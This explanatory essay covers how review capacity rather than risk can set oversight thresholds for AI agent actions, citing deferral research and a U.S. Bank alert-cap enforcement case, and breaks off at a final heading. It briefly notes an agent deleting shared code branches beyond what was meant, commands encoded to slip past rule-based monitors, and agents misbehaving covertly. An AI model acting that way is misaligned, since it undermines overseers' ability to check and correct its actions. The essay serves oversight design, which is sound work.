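# When human review capacity, not risk, decides which AI actions get oversight

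## How an AI action comes to be reviewed by a person

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, and moving money. A chatbot gives its user an answer, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and many of them change something outside the conversation. Most are harmless, but a few delete the wrong files or publish something confidential, and some of that damage is permanent.

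The usual safeguard is human oversight, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe as the way people monitor an automated system, check its work, step in or overrule it. In the simplest version, a person approves every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this impossible for long chains of actions and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

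Figures from the AI company Anthropic show why the problem is pressing now. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than most firms, so other workplaces are probably heading toward these numbers rather than already there.

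People cannot review every action, so oversight is limited by review capacity, which is the number of reviews the available people can complete properly in a given time. Capacity depends on the review budget, the staff hours an organisation chooses to assign to review. Ten reviewers who each work six hours a day on reviews, at ten minutes a case, can complete 360 reviews a day. If the agents take 50,000 actions a day, the organisation needs a way to choose which 360 a person sees.

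### From a command to a decision

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, and copies may exist both on the programmer's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, reports a case like this from an internal incident log. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, though the programmer may have meant only the local copies.

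A review system can use fixed rules to sort an agent's actions before they run. Reading a file or searching a folder changes nothing, so Claude Code allows those actions. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, where the programmer can inspect and reverse the edits. A deletion on a shared server fits neither rule and needs further review.

The closer look often produces a risk score, a number that estimates how likely or how bad the harm from an action is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built and tested a system that scores actions from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. The wording of a command is a poor guide to its risk. The Unix command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, but if the folder holds only downloaded packages, a developer can download them again in a few minutes.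 The same command can also be encoded so that a rule that searches for the letters "rm" will not find it.

The system then compares the risk score with a threshold and escalates any action that scores above it, meaning that it sends the action to a human reviewer. If the branch deletion scores 70, the system escalates it when the threshold is 60, but the same deletion runs without review when the threshold is 75.

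A score of 70 is also less reliable than it looks, because reviewers can disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but this kind of disagreement is familiar. How much risk to tolerate is partly a policy decision, so a scoring model can't settle it by predicting more accurately.

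Guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends giving the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The reviewer then approves or rejects the action. If nobody responds in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, specifies denial as the default when no reviewer can reach a case while the action can still be reversed.

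### Before the action or after it

The path just described is an approval gate, in which a person reviews an action before it runs and the agent waits for the answer. In the enterprise system that *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) presents, an action above the threshold stays pending, even if the system restarts, until a person confirms it. The alternative is after-the-fact review, in which people read logs or transcripts once the action has run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists both among the common patterns, along with a mixed one in which the agent runs freely until some signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask.

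A gate can prevent harm, but the agent and whoever wanted the work done have to wait for the request to be reviewed. After-the-fact review delays no one, and the reviewer can read the whole run and notice that five innocuous steps added up to something bad, which is hard to see from one pending command. But by then the branches have been deleted. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is notification, not control. Whether the branch deletion is irreversible depends largely on whether someone kept a backup.

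AI companies use after-the-fact review on a large scale. According to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. Faster monitoring could eventually allow such checks before an action is taken. Either way, people can read only a small fraction of the material, so after-the-fact review needs a threshold for what reaches them, just as approval before an action does.

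### Misses and false alarms

Any threshold produces two kinds of error: misses, which are harmful actions the system lets through without review, and false alarms, which are harmless actions it sends to a person. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

The two errors are rarely equally serious. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to bothering a reviewer with a safe action, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that the system should have blocked. With those values, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, and catching every dangerous action meant escalating nearly every safe one too. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio and acknowledges that a milder one would change the result. The test set was also deliberately weighted toward risky actions, and a person should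 have seen 83 of the 125.

Almost every action in real traffic is harmless, so even a check with a low false alarm rate can send reviewers mostly false alarms. Anthropic reports that the automated check in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous ones. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that every action the check flags goes to a person. (In Claude Code, most blocked actions go back to the agent, which tries another route.) A million actions would then include 100 harmful ones, and the check would catch 83 of them. It would also flag 0.4% of the other 999,900, or about 4,000 harmless actions, so roughly one escalation in fifty would be a real problem.

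In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of escalations that are harmful is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

When *p* is tiny, the share of escalations that are real depends mostly on *f*. A check that never missed a harmful action would raise that share in the example only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of all escalations to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to around one in 12,000. These figures are rough, because 52 dangerous actions is a small sample and the base rate is an assumption. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 17% of escalations would be real, so most would still be false alarms. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure of such a system, since a check that approved every action would be right 99.99% of the time in the first example.

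By the same figures, extra caution would take more staff time. Anthropic's check has two stages, and the first, a quick filter tuned to err towards blocking, misses only 6.6% of dangerous actions but flags 8.5% of harmless ones. Sending its flags straight to people would catch about ten more harmful actions per million but raise some 81,000 more false alarms. The team of ten reviewers above would need 225 working days to read those extra false alarms.

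Reviewers spend most of their day approving actions, and they are usually right to. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. That may be true, but attentive users would approve about as many if nearly all requests were harmless. A manager who sees a long queue of harmless cases has an obvious reason to raise the threshold for review. Nearly all the cases this removes from the queue will be false alarms, but a few will be actions that needed review.

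### Three ways to place the threshold

One way to choose the threshold is to start from the risk of harm. With a risk-set threshold, the organisation decides how much risk it will accept from actions that nobody reviews, finds the threshold that keeps within that limit, and then hires enough people to handle the actions that need review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads financial documents, comes close to this approach. Its method treats the available review capacity as a constraint, but if no threshold satisfies all the constraints together, the system does not qualify to run on its own. The operator may not loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. A shortage of reviewers can therefore block the deployment, but it does not justify a laxer standard.

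*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same order of priorities to agents already running: when the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, the operator has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. *SARC* is more permissive. It says nobody can choose an escalation rule without considering staffing. When the queue is overloaded, it allows adding staff, outright blocking, automatic denial, or narrowing the escalation rule. Only the last option relieves reviewers by letting more actions run without their review.

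A capacity-set threshold depends on how many cases staff can review. If they can review 360 a day, the threshold is set so that about 360 cases fall above it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) formally describes this arrangement for AI-generated answers, in which people review the top *B* answers in a ranking and accept that any wrong answers further down stay exposed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) builds the limit into its design, with an automatic layer that routes submissions and a human layer that "receives only what capacity allows". A decent argument for this is that capping each reviewer's load leaves time to read the cases properly, and a rushed review is not worth much.

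A capacity-set system can still rank actions by risk. It can score every action and send people the 360 most dangerous ones, where 360 is the number they have capacity to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* argues that the ranking should also reflect what a reviewer can do about an error, so a moderately risky error that a reviewer can readily act on may rank above a riskier one that the reviewer can do little about. Even with that ranking, review stops after *B* items. An organisation can therefore say truthfully that its staff review the riskiest actions first without revealing how much risk remains in the actions they don't review.

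The third type, a queue-sensitive threshold, is a capacity-set threshold that rises and falls with the number of cases waiting. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, give the mathematical case for it. In their model each arriving task has a risk score *s*. Leaving the task to the algorithm carries an expected cost from errors, *c*(*s*), which grows with the score. Escalating it costs a fixed amount of labour, *h*, and also lengthens the queue for everyone behind. Write *V*(*q*) for the expected future cost when *q* tasks are already in the queue. The system should then escalate when

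*c*(*s*) > *h* + [*V*(*q* + 1) − *V*(*q*)].

The term in brackets is the value of a reviewer's time at that moment. It grows with the backlog, which raises the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that this policy is the best one within their model. They also show that the threshold should fall when the algorithm becomes less reliable, so that more cases go to reviewers.

The proof assumes that errors, wages and delays can be measured in the same unit. Under that assumption, a long enough queue can justify letting through a case that a person would have reviewed if the queue were short. This seems sensible for late card payments. Someone who thinks certain harms should always be reviewed, however long the queue is, can accept the algebra but will reject the assumption.

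### Telling them apart

Capacity is setting an organisation's review threshold if the threshold moves when staffing or volume changes but the risk of each action does not. Most organisations will say that their threshold reflects risk, and the number in the settings file doesn't show whether that is true. In the branch deletion example, capacity is setting the threshold if the deletion goes to a person in a quiet week but runs unseen in a busy one, or if it stopped going to a person in the month that two reviewers left. Risk is setting the threshold if the deletion reaches a person every time, and a busy week leads to overtime, longer waits or paused agents instead.

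The test has to compare how similar actions are handled rather than how they are scored, because a new scoring model may give the same deletion a 55 where the old one gave it a 70. The real cut-off can also move while the official threshold stays the same, if the backlog grows and staff close old cases unread. One organisation may let risk decide some reviews and capacity decide others. AWS recommends that high-risk or irreversible actions always require explicit approval. A company could follow that rule for deletions on shared servers and let staffing decide how many of its less serious cases anyone reviews.

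The distinction matters because the number of agents can grow faster than the capacity to review their actions. Wang and Rachev point out that a company can add computing power in seconds, while a team of experts has a fixed rate of work. With a fixed team, every additional agent raises a threshold set by review capacity. This raises the question of whether review can remain risk-proportional as agents multiply, meaning that the scrutiny an action receives depends on its risk and does not fall merely because there are more actions.

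## How a fixed number of reviewers moves the threshold

Suppose agents take *N* actions a day and reviewers can complete *K* reviews. Write *S*(*x*) for the share of actions with a risk score above *x*. If the organisation places its threshold at *t*, then *N* × *S*(*t*) actions go to a person. A capacity-set threshold makes that number equal to *K*, so

*S*(*t*) = *K*/*N*.

When the number of actions *N* grows and review capacity *K* stays the same, *K*/*N* falls, so the threshold has to rise until only that smaller share of actions scores above it. This happens even if no action becomes safer. Only the ratio matters, so doubling the number of agent actions raises the threshold exactly as much as dismissing half the reviewers.

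### A worked example

In this example, ten reviewers each complete 100 reviews a day, so *K* = 1,000. We assume that the scores are calibrated probabilities of harm (2% of the actions scored at 2% are harmful), that all harms are equally bad, and that reviewers catch every harmful action they review. We also assume that the share of actions scoring above *x* is 0.0001/*x*, for *x* from 0.0001 up to 1, and that the remaining 0.01% of actions score exactly 1. Most actions are therefore very safe, a few are dangerous, and about one in a thousand is harmful overall.

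Setting 0.0001/*t* equal to *K*/*N* gives *t* = 0.0001 × *N*/*K*. At 10,000 actions a day the threshold is 0.1%, and at a million it is 10%. To find the expected harm below the threshold, add up the scores of all the actions there, which gives

unreviewed harm = 0.0001 × *N* × ln(*N*/*K*).

| Actions a day | Threshold | Expected harms a day | Harms unreviewed | Share of harm reaching a reviewer |
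|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2.3 | 77% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 102 | 46 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 1,021 | 690 | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 10,210 | 9,210 | 10% |

Between the first row and the third, volume rises 100 times and unreviewed harm rises 300 times. Harm rises more than volume because the threshold also rises, leaving a wider range of risks unreviewed. Actions scoring between 0.1% and 1% are a tenth as common as those scoring between 0.01% and 0.1%, but ten times as risky, so each tenfold band of risk contains the same expected harm. The number of bands below the threshold grows from one at 10,000 actions a day to three at a million, and each band holds 100 times as many actions.

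Suppose the branch deletion from the previous section has a 5% chance of destroying a colleague's work. A reviewer sees it when there are 10,000 or 100,000 actions a day, but at a million it runs without review. At ten million, the reviewers spend their whole day on actions that are certain to be harmful, and even an action with a 90% chance of harm runs without review.

As volume rises from 10,000 actions a day to a million, the share of cases reviewers open that are harmful rises from under 1% to a third, and the number of harms they stop rises from eight a day to 330. An organisation that judged its review system by harms caught, or by the share of escalations that proved harmful, would conclude that the system had improved enormously.

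Holding the threshold at 0.1% for a million actions a day would take 100,000 daily reviews and 1,000 reviewers. About 230 harms a day would still go unreviewed, because there are 100 times as many low-risk actions as before. Keeping that total at 2.3 a day would take close to 9,800 reviewers, who would review nearly 98% of all actions. An organisation that wants to set its threshold by risk has to specify whether its limit applies to each action or to total harm. Total harm grows in proportion to volume under a per-action limit. To keep total harm within a limit, the threshold has to fall as volume rises, whereas a fixed team makes it rise.

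### Changing the assumptions

The example has a heavy tail, meaning that a small number of very risky actions account for much of the harm. A thinner tail spreads the same harm over many mildly risky actions. If the share of actions with risk above *x* falls with the square of *x*, and the average risk stays the same, the threshold moves much less than in the example, from about 0.16% at 10,000 actions a day to 1.6% at a million. But reviewers see only 32% of expected harm at the lower volume and 3% at the higher one, because there are few very risky actions to find. How far a threshold moves is therefore a poor guide to how much harm goes unreviewed.

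Poor ranking has a similar effect. If the scores had no relation to risk, a thousand reviews would cover 10% of the harm at 10,000 actions and 0.1% at a million, the same as the share of actions reviewed. More realistically, the scores might work well for half of the harm and not at all for the rest, perhaps because some agents encode their commands in ways the scoring model cannot decode. At a million actions a day, reviewers would then see the actions behind 16% of expected harm instead of 32%.

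Harms also differ in size. Suppose one action in a hundred touches something critical, such as a customer database, and would do 100 times the usual damage if it went wrong. Ranking by probability alone applies the same 10% threshold to every action. It is better to rank each action by its probability of harm multiplied by the damage it would do. At a million actions a day, this lowers the threshold for critical actions to 0.2% and raises it for ordinary ones to 20%, so the same thousand reviews cover 48% of the expected damage instead of 32%. Coverage of critical actions still falls as volume grows. Under the better ranking, people review all 100 critical actions at 10,000 actions a day, but only about 500 of the 10,000 critical actions at a million a day.

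### The price of an hour of review

A threshold also reveals what an organisation is willing to pay for review, whether or not anyone there has thought about it in those terms. One more review would go to an action just below the threshold, whose chance of harm is roughly *t*. So the value of one more hour is

reviews per hour × *t* × cost of a harm.

If the reviewers work eight hours, they complete 12.5 reviews an hour. An extra hour of review is then worth about $125 at the 0.1% threshold and $12,500 at the 10% threshold, if each harm costs $10,000.

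The threshold also implies a value for preventing a harm. Say an hour of a reviewer's time costs $50. An organisation that declines to buy another hour at the 0.1% threshold is acting as though preventing a harm were worth less than $4,000. If it still declines at a million actions a day, it is acting as though preventing one were worth less than $40, even though nobody decided that harms had become a hundred times less important. If the scores rank actions well but are not true probabilities, the organisation can review a sample from just under the threshold and use the share that proves harmful in place of *t*.

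The same price appears in the mathematics of deferral, the study of when an automated system should hand a case to a person. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, consider a system that may send at most a share *b* of its cases to people. Let *d* be the expected loss if the model decides a case minus the expected loss if a person does. They prove that the best policy sends a case to a person when *d* exceeds a cut-off, and that this cut-off is the value of *τ*, zero or above, that minimises the average of

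*τb* + max(*d* − *τ*, 0).

Here *τ* acts as a penalty on each case sent to a person. If it is too low, the share of cases worth sending exceeds *b*, and if it is too high, reviewers sit idle. The minimum is where the demand for review equals the supply. Economists call such a number a shadow price. In the worked example, a person catches every harm, so *d* is the risk score, *b* is *K*/*N*, and *τ* is the threshold. If people have time for every case they would handle better than the model, *τ* is zero.

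*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of penalty to a language model backed by experts. As in Wang and Rachev's rule, the penalty includes the delay that each review imposes on later cases.

### The case for letting capacity decide

The best argument for a capacity-set threshold is that a team that can do only 1,000 reviews should spend them on the 1,000 riskiest actions. Any other choice leaves out some action that is riskier than one it includes, and swapping the two would prevent more harm. A lower threshold would only add cases that nobody has time to review.

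*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) proves a version of this for public services that can assess only part of a population. To find as many of the people in greatest need as possible, the agency should rank everyone by their probability of belonging to that group and work down the list until its capacity runs out. Because only the ranking matters, an agency whose scoring model overstates every risk by a factor of two would still pick the same cases with a capacity-set threshold, but far more with a fixed limit of 0.1%.

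Some evidence suggests that concentrating reviewers' attention also works for overseeing AI agents. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues on catching agents that misbehave covertly. Sending people only the cases an automated monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. As Jarmak notes, the setting was a purpose-built test, not ordinary software review, and the gain may not hold at other false-alarm rates.

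The argument takes *K* as given. That is hard to fault for the person who runs the queue on a given day, but somebody chose *K*, and making the best use of a thousand reviews doesn't show that a thousand was a sensible number. In the worked example, at a million actions a day, hiring ten more reviewers would lower the threshold from 10% to 5% and bring another 69 harms a day under review. At $50 an hour, that would cost $4,000 a day, or less than $60 for each harm.

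Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the same choice, between better predictions and more capacity, on German employment records. Their model predicted how long 274,515 jobseekers would stay out of work and explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for such predictions. Assessing 10% of jobseekers found 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for over a year, and assessing 25% found 56%. When capacity was scarce, increasing it generally found more of the people at risk than a similar-sized improvement in the predictions did, except when the model explained almost nothing or was already close to perfect.

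This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence about agent oversight. About 15% of the German unemployment spells were long-term, whereas harmful agent actions may be one in a thousand or rarer. The comparison also leaves out costs, and an improved scoring model can be copied to every agent while each new reviewer needs a salary.

### What reviewers never see

The argument also assumes that the scores are right, which becomes harder to check as the threshold rises. In the setting Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns whether an answer was correct only when it sends the question to an expert. If early results make it too confident about some type of question, it stops sending that type and no longer gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. An organisation that reviews only its highest-scoring actions has the same problem with everything below the threshold.

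Their remedy is an algorithm that starts by treating the language model's accuracy as zero at every level of confidence and raises its estimate only as far as completed reviews support. It therefore sends uncertain cases to experts more often at first, partly to learn from them. Similarly, the algorithm in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) sends some social media posts to reviewers mainly to improve later decisions, but it lets only one such post wait at a time so that these posts don't crowd out the rest.

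So even with *K* fixed, the thousand highest-scoring actions are not necessarily the best ones to review today, because reviewing a few lower-scoring ones can improve the ranking for months. But both papers assume that human reviewers give correct answers, and mistaken reviews would train the system on wrong ones.

### Where a review changes the outcome

A more basic objection is that a high score measures danger, while a review is useful only if it changes what happens. In the worked example, the most dangerous actions are also the ones where review helps most, because every unreviewed action runs and every review catches the harm. This no longer holds once the system can block actions by itself.

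Suppose a harm costs *H* and blocking a harmless action costs *B*. For an action with probability of harm *p*, the system can let it run, at an expected cost of *pH*, or block it, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. It picks the cheaper option. A reviewer who always judges correctly removes that remaining cost, so the review is worth

min(*pH*, (1 − *p*)*B*).

Review is most valuable when allowing and blocking an action have the same expected loss. This happens when the probability of harm is *p* = *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the loss from a wrongful block and *H* is the loss from a harm. If a harm is fifty times as bad as a wrongful block, the most valuable review is of an action with about a 2% chance of harm. An action that is certain to be harmful needs no reviewer, since the system can block it.

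At a million actions a day, blocking everything above 2% would let about 530 harmful actions run, compared with 690 when reviewers take the top thousand and everything else runs. It would also block about 4,500 harmless actions a day, and the team could review and release only a fraction of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a blocked action causes, which may be very little for a coding agent that can try another route.

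Content moderation has long worked roughly this way. Lykouris and Weng describe a common practice in which the platform sets two thresholds, removes posts that score above the upper one, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. They argue that a middling score is only an approximate guide to which posts people should review. Some types of post have a middling average score but vary little, while others look safe on average but vary a great deal, and a person may add more by reading the second type.

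Reviewers' accuracy also matters. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and concentrating the doctors' time on the others reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images, so the gain depended on identifying those images. Similarly, if a dangerous command is so obscure that a reviewer would approve it anyway, sending it to that reviewer uses up a review without preventing harm.

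Ranking by risk can work very badly, as an experiment outside AI oversight shows. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned over 53,000 New York college students to receive either extra reminders to renew their financial aid or only the usual emails. Targeting the students least likely to renew did very poorly, even though they might seem to need reminders most. Students with middling chances gained the most, and reminding the best-chosen half of all students achieved around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

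That result does not generalise neatly. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examines five randomised trials, on subjects from job training to acupuncture for headaches. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited somewhat more on average, and targeting by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, though the differences were within the margin of error. Targeting by estimated benefit clearly beat targeting by risk in only one trial, on class sizes in Tennessee. In simulations with much more accurate estimates of benefit, targeting by benefit did better in all five.

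Ranking by risk is a reasonable choice for an organisation that knows little about where its reviewers help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, and that past data cannot confirm the estimate, because nobody observes the same case both with and without the intervention. A company with a log of its reviewers' decisions can at least see which kinds of action they regularly reject and which they always approve, but it still has to find out whether those decisions were right.

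### Assigning cases under a workload limit

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that accounts for workload limits when assigning fraud alerts to a team of reviewers. Earlier methods sent each case to whoever was most likely to judge it correctly, so an analyst who was better than everyone else would get every case.

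DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. A second model, trained on past decisions, estimates the probability that each analyst would judge the case correctly. An optimiser then takes a whole batch, such as a day's alerts, and looks for the assignment with the most correct decisions, weighting mistakes by their cost and keeping each analyst within their case limit. A manager can change the limits each day without retraining the models.

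The test used synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, and nine simulated analysts. A separate model first flagged some applications, and DeCCaF divided these between the analysts and the classifier. Across six scenarios, it reduced errors, weighted by their seriousness, by 8.4% on average, and it was clearly better than the alternatives in five. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest applicant had the lowest weight, it did no better than assigning cases at random, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance.

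Simulated analysts follow tidy statistical rules, so the gain with real analysts could be larger or smaller. Alves and colleagues also warn that the system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured performance then suffers. They suggest assigning everyone some cases at random so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

Better assignment makes each review more effective but does not change *K*. If a similar method cut the unreviewed harm in the worked example by 8.4% at a million actions a day, that harm would return to 690 once the number of actions grew by about 8%.

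## A bank that set its alert limits by staff numbers

For at least five years, U.S. Bank decided which customers' accounts to investigate using a threshold set by how many alerts its staff could review. It was the fifth-largest bank in the United States when the government penalised it in 2018. The case is unusually well documented because the government's filings quote internal memos about the threshold.

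US law requires banks to look for money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime. Banks use software to scan account activity for signs of it, a practice called transaction monitoring. Each alert from the software flags an account for an investigator to examine, much as a system for overseeing AI agents escalates an action. If the investigator finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government.

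The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, restates the rule that a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts. A shortage of investigators does not exempt a bank from this duty.

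### How the caps worked

U.S. Bank's monitoring software had two parts. One scored each month's activity by how unusual it was for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank followed the software vendor's advice and set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of flagging every account above a given score. The number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank grew over that period. An account with a high score could escape investigation because 500 others scored higher.

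The other part consisted of 22 rules, called queries, that searched for particular suspicious patterns. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts from the six queries that produced the most. It also blocked the queries from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one.

The bank applied this rule no matter how suspicious the new activity looked, and even if the first alert had ended in a report. Such a rule has a reasonable motive, since an investigator who has just cleared an account may learn little from seeing it again a week later. But a 2013 review of only three queries concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. Some alerts that the software did raise also went unread. In June 2013 the bank found that wire transfers had triggered alerts on more than 57,000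 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, and that staff had reviewed fewer than 100.

The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period, and still only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In December 2009 the anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and projected a 47% rise in alerts and a 123% rise in inquiries from law enforcement. The officer asked again about hiring in April 2010. FinCEN found that the chief compliance officer instead adjusted the monitoring to match the existing staff.

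By 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a bank employee had written that the number of query alerts staff worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and had called this a risk. Returning to the 2004 limit would have added 1,000 alerts a month, or about 33 for each of 30 investigators. This was a real increase in workload, but a bank of this size could have hired more staff to handle it.

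### Testing just below the threshold

The strongest evidence against the caps came from the bank's own below-threshold testing. To decide whether to move the alert limit, staff investigated a sample of cases just below it as if they were alerts, and counted how many led to a report.

U.S. Bank began running these tests on its queries in 2007. According to FinCEN, bank staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed this way over the previous year had led to a report. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the averages between 30% and 80%, perhaps because the rate differed from query to query. On either account, the bank was ignoring cases that were very likely to need a report.

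The test works because an organisation that sets a threshold by risk should be willing to miss the cases just below it. If half of those cases turn out to be reportable, the bank can't have set its threshold at the point where cases stopped being suspicious.

A bank's response to a high rate is better evidence of whether staffing set the threshold than the rate alone, because a bank can also base its threshold on risk and get it wrong in good faith. A bank that had made an honest mistake would lower the threshold and find people to handle the extra alerts, as some U.S. Bank employees wanted to do. U.S. Bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept exposing a problem it was not fixing. In 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer had warned that a regulator could "very easily argue" that the test results called for more investigations.

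The same figure gives a rough estimate of what the skipped reviews would have cost. At a 50% rate, every two extra investigations would have produced one report. If an investigation took four hours at $50 an hour, each additional report would have cost $400. The maximum penalty for wilfully failing to file one was at least $25,000. Assuming the bank expected to pay that maximum whenever it was caught, skipping the reviews would have saved money only if the chance of being caught was below 2%.

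Testing below the threshold also takes little work. In 2014 a consultant sampled 68 accounts that queries had flagged but that fell below the alert limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 50%, but even 27% would be hard to defend. For the part of the software that scored whole accounts, the consultant found 21 such cases among 97.

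The method measures only the layer just below the threshold, and the share of real cases is usually smaller further below it. When U.S. Bank later re-examined old transactions, it generated 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about one for every eleven alerts, though that exercise also covered failings other than the caps. A bank that assumed the 50% rate held at every level below the threshold would hire far too many investigators.

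The test also misses anything the software never scores. U.S. Bank let non-customers send money through Western Union at its branches but did not run those transfers through its monitoring software. In 2012 the branches handled $582 million in Western Union transfers, about half of them for non-customers. A random sample of all branch transactions would include some of these non-customer transfers, which a sample of near-miss alerts would miss.

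### What the bank missed and what it paid

In October 2015 U.S. Bank agreed to a consent order with its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It then reviewed past transactions and filed the 2,121 late reports, which covered more than $700 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of them, covering more than $318 million, to alert suppression. Those reports averaged about $208,000 each, so the caps also suppressed alerts about substantial sums.

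Of the 1,528 reports, 987 came from periods between July 2012 and June 2014, when caps were in force. The other 541 came from a review of September 2015 to February 2016, after the bank had begun lifting the caps, so their connection to the caps is less clear. But the total may also be too low as a measure of the caps' effect, because the look-backs covered only selected six-month periods and the caps lasted for years. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept one monthly limit at 1,000 instead of cutting it to 500.

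In February 2018 FinCEN fined the bank $185 million and the OCC fined it $75 million. The bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to the Justice Department and admitted wilfully failing to maintain an effective programme. The sums overlap, since FinCEN accepted $70 million plus the forfeiture as full payment of its penalty. The penalties also cover other failings, including the Western Union transfers and about 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions, so nobody can say what the caps alone cost. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, who had led compliance and then operational risk at the bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

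The OCC had warned U.S. Bank several times that fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff would lead to trouble. In 2010, two years before U.S. Bank stopped its testing, FinCEN had also publicly penalised Wachovia, a large bank, for failings that included limiting alerts to suit the number of staff available. In its 2018 assessment, FinCEN said it had told the industry that it considered such caps reckless.

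Some of the bank's managers evidently knew the caps would look bad. When new officials took over the anti-money-laundering programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, and said regulators already knew about the practice and had tacitly approved it. In 2013 the compliance chief deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. A threshold set by review capacity can thus become hard to correct from inside an organisation, because the people who could fund more reviewers may never learn that more are needed.

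The regulators held that a bank's risk must determine its staffing. Under the federal examination manual, as the U.S. Department of Justice quotes it, a bank's compliance resources should be "based on the bank's risk profile". Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, said that U.S. Bank had chosen to cap its alerts "rather than to increase capacity". In the previous section's terms, the regulators did not accept *K* as fixed.

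### The case for reporting less

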